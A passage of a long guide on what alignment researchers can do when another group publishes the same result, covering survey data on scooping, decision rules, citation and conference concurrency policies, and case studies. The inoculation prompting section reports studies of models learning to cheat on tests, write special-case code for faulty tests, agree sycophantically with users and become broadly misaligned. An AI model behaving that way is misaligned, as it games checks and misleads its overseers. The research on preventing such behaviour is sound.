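In September 2019, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project. The 822 who replied put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27 percent on average, compared with 3 percent in the data. They were then asked to imagine that a rival had published in *Science* and would receive 100 citations. They expected 41 for themselves, a loss of 59 percent, compared with a measured loss of 21 percent. They also gave themselves a 67 percent chance of publishing at all, whereas 85 percent of scooped projects in the data were published.

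(The two drafts and a magazine article give different numbers of replies. Both drafts have 915, and Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) has 877. The 59 percent is the same in all of them.)

The imagined project was better than most real ones, so Hill and Stein repeated the comparison with races in which one paper was published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser learned of the rival soon after uploading. The chance of being scooped on such a project was 8 percent, still far below the respondents' estimate of 27 percent. The citation loss was about 14 percent, which makes the respondents look even more pessimistic. They were more accurate about journal rank, which fell more than six times as much in these races as in the full sample, though they expected an even larger fall.

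Only 9 percent of the scientists who received the survey answered it, and people who worry about scooping may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have counted it as scooping when a rival published something related about their protein, which would not appear in the data. These reasons seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Hill told Kellogg Insight that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not".

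### Does this apply to alignment?

Hill and Stein suspect that their broad conclusions hold for other basic life sciences, but claim no more than that. As far as they knew, no other field had the data for an equally reliable estimate. In machine learning, the nearest substitute for the Protein Data Bank might be ICLR's public submissions. These include rejected papers, but not projects that groups dropped before submitting.

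Coming second should be less of a setback in alignment than in structural biology. A second paper on a protein's structure mostly confirms the first, but two alignment papers with the same main claim can use different models, methods and tests, so a reader often has reason to cite both. But an alignment researcher who has read about a new method on one model may assume that it works on others and ignore the second paper. The differences between the two papers may also matter only to their authors.

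In structural biology, most of the loss from being scooped came from papers ending up in worse journals. Another reason to expect a smaller loss in alignment research is that researchers often read a paper on arXiv or a forum months before any conference accepts it, so the reviewers' decision affects less of its readership. That decision still matters a good deal to a doctoral student who needs accepted papers.

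Much of the credit in alignment is also informal, such as invitations, job offers, grants and being the person others ask about a topic, and citation counts don't capture it. In Hill and Stein's appendix, scooped papers had roughly 40 percent fewer downloads in Mendeley, a reference manager, and somewhat fewer news stories. If attention in alignment works similarly, citations could understate the loss. But people in a small field may also more easily remember that two groups did the work.

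It is hard to tell whether the finding about delays applies to alignment research, because the field moves so quickly. Groups that start from the same paper may finish within weeks of each other, and delays that short did not hurt structural biologists. But three weeks may be a long time in a field whose experiments take two months, so it is not safe to assume that an alignment group can finish a month late without harm.

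The remaining evidence is testimony and single cases. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has said that other groups had scooped three of his five most cited papers. This is good evidence that a scooped paper can do very well, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because a list of his most cited papers would leave out any scooped paper that nobody read.

Cunningham and colleagues had already submitted their paper to ICLR, whose deadline was in late September, when Anthropic's came out. Their paper's acceptance therefore resembles that of the scooped papers that still got into *Science*, but it is at best a partial example of a scooped paper because it was second only on the MLP results. Hoagy Cunningham later worked with Anthropic's interpretability team, which suggests that the overlap did him no lasting harm. But the evidence for this is one co-authored post, which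 does not show when or why he joined the work, and scooped researchers who left the field would be much harder to find.

### The researcher's loss and the field's loss

In the invented example, Group A had worked on its sandbagging probe for about eleven weeks when Group B published. Group A loses some credit, but much of it goes to Group B. The field gets a working probe two months before Group A planned to submit its paper. The field loses whatever else Group A could have done in those eleven weeks, minus the value of Group A's experiments as a check on Group B's.

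Someone who mainly wants there to be a way to detect sandbagging therefore loses the duplicated effort when scooped but still gets the result. Being scooped may even be good news, because the result came sooner and Group A can move on to another problem. The personal loss can be large while the field's loss is small, because much of what a scooped researcher regrets losing goes to somebody else.

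This is less comforting if Group A now abandons its experiments. In structural biology, the losing team's data become public within a year whatever the team does. Nothing similar happens in alignment, so both groups spend time on experiments but the field gets results from only one. The loss is greater if Group B's experiments were the weaker set.

Credit also helps researchers get the jobs and funding they need for later work. A student who needs a first-author paper to get a job, or a small non-profit that needs a result to show its funder, may be unable to continue without that credit. If alignment resembles structural biology in this respect, newcomers are the most likely to leave, and the field loses the work they would have done. This gives even researchers who do not care about recognition some reason to care who receives it.

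The prospect of losing a race also changes what people do beforehand. They can work harder and publish sooner, but they can also become secretive, and in a companion study Hill and Stein found that competition led to rushed, lower-quality work. Hill and Stein did not try to calculate whether science gains or loses overall from rewarding priority as much as it does. Some of the harm, however, comes from how much scientists expect to lose, and structural biologists expect to lose far more from being scooped than they usually do.

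## What can a group do when another has the same result?

A group that learns of a rival project can finish as planned, refocus on what sets its own project apart, merge with the other group, coordinate the release, publish a comparison note, or stop. The choice depends mainly on how much the two results overlap and how much work each group has left. It also depends on whether the other group has published. Before then, the two groups can still agree on a plan, but a group that learns of its rival from a finished paper usually has to decide alone.

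A group can easily overestimate the overlap at first. In 4 gravitons' blog post *Scooped Is a Spectrum* (2015), a physicist who had recently been scooped, at least in part, describes first assuming that a project of a few weeks was dead and only later seeing being scooped as a matter of degree. Group A, from the invented example, could check the overlap by listing its experiments and marking the ones whose questions Group B's paper already answers. Group A may already have results from a larger model or from reworded test questions, which Group B may not have tried.

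### When each response fits

| Response | Overlap | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Finish as planned | Partial, or large but with different models or tests | The group is nearly done |
| Refocus on what differs | The main result is the same, but some questions are still open | The group has time to change its plan |
| Merge | Large, and each group has something the other lacks | Both groups have a lot left to do |
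| Coordinate the release | Large | Both groups are nearly done and neither has published |
| Publish a comparison note | Almost complete | The group has results but no draft |
| Stop | Almost complete | The group has barely started |

A group that is nearly done should usually finish, because little work remains and people will still read a second paper. Cunningham's team was in this position when Anthropic's paper came out. A group with more work left can often do better by changing its plan. Group A might drop the experiments that repeat Group B's and test the probe on models trained to hide their abilities. Group B may already be doing the same, since it is well placed to see the next step from its own paper, but Group A can ask.

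Merging saves effort only if the groups would otherwise duplicate work they have not yet done. Suppose that two groups each need another month for nearly the same experiments. If they merge, only one group has to run them, which saves the other a month. But agreeing on a plan, sharing code and turning two drafts into one might take each group two weeks, and that uses up the whole saving. If each group had four months of the same work left, merging would save four months of one group's time and cost the same two weeks each. (These numbers are invented, and merging also makes sense when the groups have different strengths.)

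Groups that are too far along to merge can still publish on the same day, so that neither scoops the other. The group that is ahead gives up its lead, so it will agree only if it thinks the other group's goodwill, or the effect of two papers appearing together, is worth more.

A comparison note can replace a second paper. Huben wrote his after both papers were out, but a group with results and no draft can write one in a few days. Stopping without publishing makes sense only for a group that has no results yet. Any other group can at least put its numbers and code online.

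### A worked decision

Suppose Group B publishes when Group A has two months of work left on a project with the same result. The project would have been worth 10 units of value, but Group B's paper reduces that to 4. Finishing would therefore produce 2 units a month. The best new project that Group A can think of would produce 1 unit a month, so Group A should finish.

Now suppose that Group B's paper is more thorough and leaves Group A only 1 unit. Finishing would produce half a unit a month, and Group A should move on. It might still spend a week on a comparison note first. A week is about a quarter of a month, so the note costs 0.25 units of the new project. If it preserves half of the remaining value, Group A's options over the next two months are:

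- finish the old project: 1 unit
- start the new project at once: 2 units
- write the note, then start the new project: 0.5 + 1.75 = 2.25 units

In general, a group should finish if

V / T > r

where V is the value that finishing would still add, T is the time it would take, and r is the value per unit of time of the best alternative. With two months left and an alternative worth 1 unit a month, Group A should finish if more than 2 units remain.

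The formula leaves out the eleven weeks Group A has already spent, because the group cannot get them back. It also leaves out the original 10 units. A researcher who compares the 4 remaining units with the 10 she hoped for may give up a project that is still twice as good as her alternative.

The hard part is estimating V and r. People who have just been scooped probably put V too low, given how much Hill and Stein's respondents overestimated the harm of being scooped. They may also put r too high, because the new project hasn't run into problems yet and could be scooped too. If Group A would need a month to choose a topic and set up its code, that month produces nothing, so two months on the new project are worth 1 unit rather than 2.

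V also depends on whose interests it measures. A student who needs a paper to graduate may be right to finish a project even if dropping it would be better for the field.

### Inoculation prompting

In early October 2025, two groups released papers on the same new training method on the same day, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. The groups had learned of each other's work before either published, and had agreed on the name and the date.

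Inoculation prompting is a method for training on data that teach a model something useful and something unwanted at once. Suppose a developer has a set of programming problems with solutions that cheat. Each solution passes the one test shown in the problem by returning the expected answer, and fails on any other input. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, would teach the model to write Python but also to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the solutions but adds an instruction to each problem asking for code that passes only the given test, then trains the model on the result. When people later use the model without that instruction, it cheats less than it would have if it had been trained on the original prompts.

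Both groups give roughly the same explanation of why asking for a behaviour during training can help a developer avoid it. Training changes a model to the extent that the examples differ from what the model would have written anyway. If the instruction already makes the model cheat, the examples teach it little new about cheating, so training puts less pressure on it to cheat in general. It can still learn other things from the examples, such as correct syntax.

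Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the method by fine-tuning GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on maths questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. In another test, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model trained without the instruction answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When only the Spanish examples had the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

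The more important application was to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this for three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow habit. One of the datasets contained only unusual tastes in art and music.

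Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, worked mostly with small open models and concentrated on whether the method gets in the way of learning useful skills. They had four datasets:

- programming solutions that cheat on tests
- restaurant reviews in which any mention of the ambience goes with a high rating
- maths conversations in which the user is always right, so that a model learns to agree with users
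- replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic

In the programming case, all of the training solutions cheated, but two of the four inoculation prompts still produced a model that wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. Four instructions unrelated to cheating, such as a request not to use the language C#, worked much less well. The wording could also matter a lot. In the maths conversations, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's habit of agreeing with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt far less effective.

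The two papers also offer different evidence for their shared explanation. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and compared this with how well it worked as an inoculation. The two were correlated in four of five cases, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was a model that had never learned to follow instructions. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, yet some still worked as inoculations, which the explanation does not easily account for. Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect. Neither test is conclusive, but they have different weaknesses, so together they make the explanation more credible than either does alone.

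### One name and one release day

According to the joint announcement, also called *Inoculation prompting*, the groups learned of each other too late for merging to make sense, so they decided to coordinate the name and the release instead. Wichers and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that Daniel Tan suggested the name when the groups discovered they were testing the same idea. Each paper cites the other as concurrent work, and the announcement links to both and lists what each tested.

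The two papers make the same central claim, so either group could have scooped the other, but their experiments hardly overlap. Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment and hidden triggers, whereas Wichers and colleagues measured how well the models learned skills a developer would want. If one group had rushed its paper out a few weeks earlier, the other would have had to present its experiments as a follow-up.

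The shared name probably helped readers as much as the shared date. A search for "inoculation prompting" finds both papers, and later forum posts have used the term for variants such as "inoculation adapters". The joint announcement also gave the two groups one place to answer questions, and in the comments they found that their results conflicted on one point.

According to the announcement, the coordination went smoothly partly because the people involved cared more about impact than about who got the credit. This is a participant's account, and groups whose negotiations fail seldom write about them. These groups may also have found it easier than most to trust each other, because Samuel Marks of Anthropic helped supervise the Wichers paper and Tan and colleagues thank him for feedback on theirs.

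At the same time, a third project by Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues applied a related idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers rather than from examples. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), they had the model answer prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trained it on those answers as though the prompts had permitted misbehaviour. This reduced, among other things, the model's tendency to write special-case code for faulty tests.

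The third paper was concurrent with the other two but not independent of the Wichers paper. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz, Nevan Wichers and Aram Ebtekar are co-authors of both. People on both teams can easily keep them from doing the same experiments. Whether or not anyone planned it, the work was clearly divided, because both inoculation papers tested only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning for later. The third paper appeared within about a week of the others, kept its own name for the method, and was on the programme of ICML 2026.

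All three groups started from the same finding. Earlier in 2025, a paper on emergent misalignment by Jan Betley, Tan and others had reported that training a model on insecure code did not make it misbehave generally if the prompts asked for the insecure code for teaching purposes. The announcement lists this finding among the closely related ideas. The finding contains most of the idea of inoculation prompting, so it is not surprising that several people saw the next step within a few months.

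### Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

In December 2024, two groups posted the same improvement to sparse autoencoders about a week apart, under the same name. They had worked independently and later merged.

The improvement addresses a fault called feature absorption, which is caused by the penalty on active features. Suppose that a model's activation for the name "Lily" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for female words in general and one for Lily. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2α. But if the Lily feature points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the activation alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.4α. Training therefore favours a Lily feature that has absorbed "female", and a general feature that responds to female words except "Lily". Someone who looks only at the general feature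 might conclude that the model does not represent Lily as a female name. The fault gets worse in larger dictionaries because they have room for more of these specific features.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in a fixed order and requires the first few to do a reasonable job without the rest. Its reconstruction error is a sum:

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

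Here x̂₁ is the estimate of x from the first group of features alone, x̂₂ is the estimate from the first two groups, and x̂ₙ uses the whole dictionary. In the example, let the general feature be in the first group and the Lily feature in the second. If the two features stay separate, the first group rebuilds the "female" part of the activation and leaves an error of 1. If the Lily feature has absorbed "female", nothing in the first group is active and the error is 2. The full dictionary leaves no error either way. Absorption now adds 1 to the error and reduces the penalty by only about 0.6α, so it lowers the total loss only if α is above about 1.7.

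Noa Nabeshima posted first. She had tested the method on artificial data whose true features she knew, and on a small four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Bart Bussmann soon commented that he had been working on something very similar and would publish it the following week. He said the method greatly reduced absorption in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. He asked whether Nabeshima planned to continue and offered to collaborate, or at least coordinate to avoid duplicating work. Nabeshima replied that he had probably explored directions she had not, such as better benchmarks and larger models, and suggested a call.

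Bussmann published his own post as planned, with a section comparing the two versions. By March 2025 the two projects had become one paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025). Bussmann and Nabeshima are joint first authors and tossed a coin for the order of their names. The paper, written with Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, appeared at ICML 2025.

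The merged paper uses Nabeshima's artificial data and children's-story model to show how absorption arises, and Gemma-2-2B to show that the method works at a larger scale. With an average of 40 active features per token, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on Gemma, while a comparable ordinary SAE had a rate of 0.49. The nested SAE explained slightly less of the variation in the activations (70 percent rather than 72) and took about 50 percent longer to train.

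The merger also let the authors compare their two designs. Nabeshima had drawn new group sizes at random for each batch of training data, whereas Bussmann had used five fixed sizes. In the merged paper, random sizes did about as well on most measures and slightly worse on two, so the authors used fixed sizes for their main experiments on Gemma. With two separate papers, readers would have had to guess how much this difference mattered, because the models and tests also differed.

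Merging worked here even after both groups had gone public because they had published forum posts, which are much less finished than conference papers. Bussmann and Nabeshima still had a paper to write and many tests to run, and each had material that the other needed. The inoculation groups had not yet gone public when they thought it too late to merge, but they had two nearly complete papers, and a merger would mostly have meant rewriting them.

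When two groups merge their papers, they have to divide the credit again, and somebody may end up with less of it. Patrick Leask, who had taken part in early discussions on Bussmann's side, appears in the merged paper's acknowledgements rather than among its authors. Once the groups plan their experiments together, their later results are also no longer independent checks on each other, though in this case the December posts had already provided that check.

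Another group, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), separately introduced a method also called a Matryoshka SAE in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, published in February. They applied it to CLIP, a model that links images with text. For each input, their version rebuilds the activation from the strongest feature, then from the strongest two, four, eight and so on, and adds up the errors, so the features have no fixed order. They wanted a better balance between accuracy and sparsity rather than less absorption. The two projects overlapped so little that there was not much reason to merge. But both took their name from an earlier technique, Matryoshka representation learning, so readers now have to check which method a paper is referring to.

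### The OthelloGPT exchange

A smaller case from March 2024 involved OthelloGPT, a small language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers like it because they always know the true state of the board, and can check whether an SAE finds features that correspond to it. One researcher posted the results of such a check. A member of another team, which had done the project in a training group led by Neel Nanda, commented that the team had got extremely similar results with SAEs of several sizes. The team had not written up its results, and the commenter joked that after this post they no longer had to.

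The post's author was glad of the confirmation and suggested a note listing only the differences in methods and results. The author said people had liked Huben's note and wanted more.

The suggestion was good. The second team's code was online, but readers can't learn which numbers matched, or how closely, from a comment that results are "extremely similar". They could have learned this from a page with both teams' settings and main results. By the reasoning in the worked decision, a full paper was probably worth too little to justify the time, but a note might have taken only a day or two.

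### What experienced researchers advise

Alignment mentors have published plenty of advice on how to choose a project, but seem to have written little about what to do after being scooped. One of the few exchanges on the subject comes from the neighbouring field of AI governance. In *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research*, posted in early 2026, an independent researcher describes starting a project and then finding that somebody else was already doing the same work. That work was not public, and none of the experts the researcher had consulted knew of it.

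Aaron Scher, who was reading job applications from governance researchers at the time, replied in the comments that similar work released at the same time would not count much against an applicant, though he would want to see some original contribution and no sign of plagiarism. He added that some researchers think people are almost never really scooped, because two projects usually differ in some important way that the second group can emphasise. He was unsure whether he agreed. The researcher answered that this advice did not fit a project still in preparation, with nothing distinct to publish.

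Scher and the researcher could both be right, because Scher's advice suits somebody with results and the researcher had only a plan. In the worked decision, almost all of T still lay ahead and V had fallen close to zero, so stopping was reasonable.

Advice from other sciences is mostly reassuring, and sometimes too reassuring. In *It's not the end of the world if your research gets 'scooped'*, Schwarzkopf (2016) says he has never seen a journal reject a paper because a similar one had come out a few months earlier. He argues that most editors and reviewers will not even know about the other study. Hill and Stein's data support this only in part, because scooped papers reached top journals less often. The argument is also weaker for alignment research, because reviewers are likely to have seen the first paper on the same few sites as everyone else.

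The governance researcher and Scher disagreed more directly about coordination. The researcher blamed a gap in coordination that no individual could close, because each expert knew only about their own work. Scher was hesitant about more coordination across organisations, since he thought governance already coordinated more than most academic fields, and he saw some benefit in several teams attempting the same question. The inoculation and Matryoshka groups managed without a central register of projects, but their members already read the same forums or knew some of the same people. A newcomer working alone usually lacks those links.

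## How should concurrent work be cited, and what protects the second paper?

A group that keeps going after being scooped has to explain in its paper how the two projects are related. Most authors do this in a sentence or two, often too vaguely for readers to tell whether the second result confirms the first.

### What a fair citation contains

Readers need to know when each result became public, what each group knew about the other's work and when, what the projects shared, and where the results agree or differ. The dates show who has priority. What the groups knew and shared determines how strongly their agreement confirms the results.

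In the invented example, Group A could write:

> Group B published a probe for sandbagging on 20 March. We had not heard of their project, and by then our probe already worked on most of the test questions. We did not change our method after reading their paper, but we added our last experiment because of it. Both groups took their questions from the same benchmark. The two probes are about equally accurate on open questions, but ours does worse on multiple-choice questions.

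The third sentence is probably the most valuable, because outsiders can't otherwise learn what Group A changed after 20 March. If Group A wrote only that Group B had "concurrently studied sandbagging", readers would learn almost none of this.

### "Concurrent", "independent" and "parallel"

Authors often use "concurrent," "independent" and "parallel" interchangeably, but two groups can do concurrent work while talking to each other every week, and nobody should call that work independent. "Parallel" has no settled meaning. It can mean "concurrent" or "independent," or it can describe two projects in the same laboratory.

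In the introduction to *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues write that a series of interim reports "independently investigated" sparse autoencoders and led to the Cunningham paper. In their section on related work, they call the same project "a parallel investigation by our colleagues". "Independently" is fair if it means that Anthropic did not direct the work, but "concurrent" would have been safer. Some readers will take "independently" to mean that the groups knew nothing of each other, when they had been in contact since the first interim report.

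On Anthropic's alignment blog, Wichers and colleagues write that Tan's group "concurrently studied, and proposed the name for," inoculation prompting, and list what that group showed. This is better than only calling the work concurrent, because readers can tell that the groups were in touch and that their experiments differed. Wichers and colleagues also describe the paper by Azarbal and others as concurrent work. That is right about the timing, but the two papers share four authors, which readers would not guess from the word "concurrent" alone.

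### Credit in the two papers of 2023

Bricken and colleagues trace the Cunningham team's project back to *Toy Models*, an earlier Anthropic paper. They also credit Sharkey and his co-authors with focusing on dictionary learning, and especially on sparse autoencoders, when Anthropic was exploring the approach as one of several. This credit is unusually precise because it separates trying an idea from choosing to concentrate on it. Elsewhere they call their method "similar to" Sharkey's, which leaves open whether they took anything from it.

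Their summary of the earlier work is less precise. They write that Sharkey's team found a large set of features in a one-layer transformer, but the model in Conjecture's December 2022 report had six layers, and the researchers were not sure they had found the right features. The summary may refer to the smaller model in the April 2023 update. They also omit the dates of the interim reports, so readers have to look up each one to work out the order.

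Cunningham and colleagues describe their paper as "Building on Sharkey et al. (2023)". The year is misleading because Sharkey's report went up in December 2022, and readers going by the citation would place it in the same year as both papers that followed. Sharkey is also the last author of the Cunningham paper, so the team was partly building on the work of one of its members.

The September paper could not discuss Anthropic's, which had not come out yet. Any group that publishes first has this problem. The group can add the discussion later by posting a new version on arXiv, but people who read the first version may never see it. Huben's comparison note solved the problem more quickly.

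In a later comment under the interim report, Sharkey described the two papers as parallel works that used the method identified in the report, or a slight modification of it. Anthropic's account starts with *Toy Models* and Sharkey's with the interim report, so each begins with the writer's own contribution. Sharkey's wording could suggest that Anthropic got sparse autoencoders from his report, but Hume's comment is good evidence that Anthropic was already using them.

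### How credit drifts

Readers can also get the order wrong on their own. After Anthropic's paper came out, somebody reviewed the interim report on the forum. The reviewer later rewrote the review, so its original wording is lost, but Sharkey objected in his reply that neither the interim report nor the Cunningham paper could reasonably count as a reproduction of Anthropic's results, given their timing and contents. The reviewer apologised for confusing the chronology and added, "So I'm now more impressed with this paper."

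Only the reviewer's belief about when the report appeared had changed. In Hill and Stein's model, readers add a bonus to whichever paper came first, and this reviewer did so in public.

The rewritten review describes the report as an early paper that Anthropic "then built on". This gets the order right but probably overstates how much Anthropic's work drew on the report, for the same reason that Sharkey's wording does.

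The original mistake is understandable, because Anthropic's paper was better known and many people would have read it first and assumed that similar work came afterwards. In 1968, Merton named a related pattern the Matthew effect. When several scientists make the same discovery, the most famous tends to get most of the credit. Authors can help prevent mistakes about which work came first by giving the month as well as the year when they cite concurrent work.

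### Do authors have to cite forum posts?

Authors should cite a forum post that influenced their work. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to cite and discuss any paper that influenced theirs, and it would be odd to exempt an influential result because it was posted on a forum. The obligation is less clear when authors never saw the post. ICLR excuses authors for not knowing about papers outside peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings, but strongly encourages them to cite related work they do know about. That seems a reasonable standard for posts too, though not knowing about a post is a weaker excuse in alignment than elsewhere, because so much of the field's work appears on two or three easily searched sites.

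Researchers can cite a forum post without giving it the same credit as the work that tested its idea. They can write that the idea was "suggested by" the post and "first shown by" the later paper, so a researcher who spends a year testing an idea doesn't have to share credit for that work with everyone who once mentioned it. Authors can edit their posts, which is a good reason to save a copy or give the date of access, but not to leave the post out.

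Anonymous review creates another problem for a group that wants to cite its own post. NeurIPS asks authors to refer to their earlier work as though somebody else had written it. If Group A cites its February interim post this way, the reviewers may conclude that another group had the idea first. Group A cannot explain that the post was its own until the paper has been accepted.

### What the conferences ask for

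Several conferences set a concurrency window, a period before the deadline, and do not require authors to compare their work with papers that came out during it. NeurIPS and ICLR define theirs quite differently.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which papers are contemporaneous | Those that appeared online after 1 March 2026, about two months before the May deadline | Those that a peer-reviewed venue published on or after 24 July 2025, two months before the deadline |
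| Preprints | Same rule as for published papers | Authors need not compare with them, however old they are |
| What authors should still do | Cite and discuss the work, and compare results where feasible | Cite the work if they know of it (encouraged, not required) |
| What reviewers may do | They should generally not recommend rejection because of the comparison | They may point the work out, but may not reject a paper for lacking a comparison |

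NeurIPS also gives extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble contemporaneous work, to check for plagiarism or missing credit. When two archival submissions share some authors, it treats each as prior work for the other. The Wichers and Azarbal papers were concurrent in the ordinary sense but would not have counted as concurrent under this rule.

ICML asks its 2026 reviewers to judge whether a paper properly positions itself among "prior/concurrent literature". If a relevant paper is missing, it asks them to consider whether including it would change the conclusions. ICML also tells reviewers that originality does not require a new method and that new insights from evaluating existing methods are equally valuable. A reviewer who follows this guidance has good reason to accept a second paper with different experiments.

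In recent years, conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) have used a three-month window for concurrent work that covers both preprints and refereed papers. Conferences revise these rules often, so it is worth checking the current call for papers. ACL Rolling Review, which runs the reviewing for these conferences, also gives authors a set of codes for reporting faults in a review. It accepts short papers of up to four pages, and its call lists reproduction reports as a common kind of short paper. This format could suit a group whose main result someone else has already published.

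These rules can't fully protect the second paper, because a reviewer who has already read the first may find the second less exciting and give it a lower score for significance without mentioning the comparison.

### One example under two rules

Suppose that in the sandbagging story, Group B's preprint appears on 20 March 2026 and Group A submits to NeurIPS that May. The preprint is contemporaneous, so reviewers should not reject Group A's paper for having the same result. Group A still has to cite and discuss the preprint. If Group B's code is public, Group A should probably also run Group B's probe on its own questions.

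Now suppose Group A needs more time and submits to ICLR in the autumn instead, and ICLR keeps the previous year's rule and sets a deadline of 24 September. Group B's preprint is now six months old, but Group A still doesn't have to compare with it unless a peer-reviewed venue published the paper before 24 July.

| Group B's paper | NeurIPS, May | ICLR, September |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint on 20 February | Prior work | No comparison required |
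| Preprint on 20 March | Contemporaneous | No comparison required |
| Preprint on 20 March, journal publication on 10 July | Contemporaneous | Prior work |

In the first row, Group B posts a month earlier, so Group A loses its protection at NeurIPS even though its own work is unchanged.

Group A could also lose that protection by taking the advice to refocus. If it redesigns its experiments after reading Group B's paper, NeurIPS counts that paper as prior work because it influenced the submission. Group A then needs the protection less, because it has results that Group B lacks. Adding a comparison presumably doesn't count as influence, since NeurIPS asks for comparisons. Under the rules, the area chair, the senior reviewer who handles the paper, decides harder cases.

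### Scoop protection at journals

Some biology journals protect the second paper more directly. In the 2018 editorial *The Importance of Being Second*, the editors of *PLOS Biology* announced that they would consider papers that confirm or extend another study if the authors submit within six months of that study's publication. *eLife* has told authors that a competing paper published while theirs is under consideration will not count against theirs. *eLife* stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review in 2023, so this promise now matters mainly when its editors choose which submissions to review.

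The *PLOS Biology* policy has an advantage over a conference window because it gives every scooped group the same six months to finish, starting when the rival's paper appears. At a conference, a group can lose its protection because its rival published a few days before a fixed date.

Hill and Stein traced most of the second paper's citation loss to the journal it appeared in, so most of the loss might disappear if every journal ignored who came first. A policy at one or two journals would do much less, particularly if the most prestigious ones did not join. In machine learning, the nearest equivalent may be the policy of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, and does not require novelty.

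### Does protection reduce rushed work?

Scoop protection might also change how people work before anyone has published. Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan explored this in *Competition for Priority Harms the Reliability of Science, but Reforms Can Help* (2021) by simulating scientists who compete to answer the same questions. In the model, a scientist who collects a larger sample gets more reliable results but takes longer, and so is more likely to be scooped. The reward for a result falls if others have already published on the question. Successful scientists pass on their habits to the next generation.

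When the simulated scientists earned much less for coming second, sample sizes shrank over the generations and research became less reliable. Raising the reward for second results, which is how the model represents scoop protection, weakened this effect. Making studies harder to start also weakened it, since that makes running many small studies less attractive. But large rewards for negative results led to smaller samples, probably because scientists were still rewarded when their studies were too small to find anything.

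A much simpler race between two groups shows why protection can help. Each group chooses a quick study, which gives a publishable result 60 percent of the time, or a careful one, which does so 90 percent of the time. A quick study always finishes before a careful one, and two studies of the same kind are equally likely to finish first. The first result is worth 1 and the second is worth s. A careful group with a quick rival can therefore expect

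0.9 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × s)

because the rival fails 40 percent of the time. The other cases work in the same way:

| Value of second result | Own study | Quick rival | Careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | Quick | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| s = 0 | Careful | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| s = 0.5 | Quick | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| s = 0.5 | Careful | 0.63 | 0.70 |

If the second result is worth nothing, a group does better with a quick study whatever its rival does. Once s, the second result's value as a fraction of the first's, is above about 0.26, the group does better with a careful study whatever its rival does.

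That threshold depends heavily on the invented numbers. If quick studies succeed 80 percent of the time, s has to be above about 0.75. Measured in citations, s was about 0.79 in Hill and Stein's data, and their survey respondents expected 0.41. In this second version, scientists who knew the true figure would work carefully, and those who believed the survey answer would rush. Telling people what coming second really costs could then help as much as a new policy. (The example also ignores the time that a quick study frees for other work, which favours rushing.)

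Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan show that the argument for scoop protection is coherent, but a simulation can't establish how large the effect would be. Hill and Stein's companion study is evidence that competition leads to rushed work, but whether protection makes people slow down is less certain. Journals and conferences control only part of the reward for coming first, and their policies can change behaviour only if researchers know about them and trust reviewers to follow them. Sample size is also a crude measure of quality in alignment research, where a careful group might spend its extra month testing more models or stronger baselines.

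Protecting the second paper could also reward imitation. Someone could read a new paper, repeat its main experiment in a few weeks and present the result as concurrent work. Alignment research has no archive like the Protein Data Bank that would expose this, so reviewers would have to ask for dated drafts or code.

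## Does posting early help?

Dated drafts can show reviewers that the second group to publish did its work independently. A public post is better evidence because anyone can check its date, and posting early may even let the group publish first. But rivals can read the post, and an unfinished result is more likely to be wrong. Whether posting early is worth it depends partly on what the group wants from it.

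### Three aims of an interim post

A group might post unfinished results to establish priority, to find others working on the same problem, or to speed up the field. A post can establish priority only if it contains enough of the main result for readers to accept that the group had it. Group A's February post, in which the probe worked on a handful of questions, was a borderline case. A paragraph about the question and the method may be enough to find others. Finding them helps most at the start of a project, when groups can still divide the work, though Bussmann and Nabeshima found each other through a forum comment when both already had results. To speed up the field, the group has to explain how to do something, ideally with code. That makes it harder to keep a lead, since the readers who benefit most are often the group's rivals.

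Conjecture's researchers wrote in their December 2022 interim report that they were posting mainly to share that a very simple method could recover features from artificial data, and to get early feedback. They also hoped others would build on the results in parallel. They did not mention priority. They left out their code to save time, which made the work harder to build on.

### How a post changes the risk

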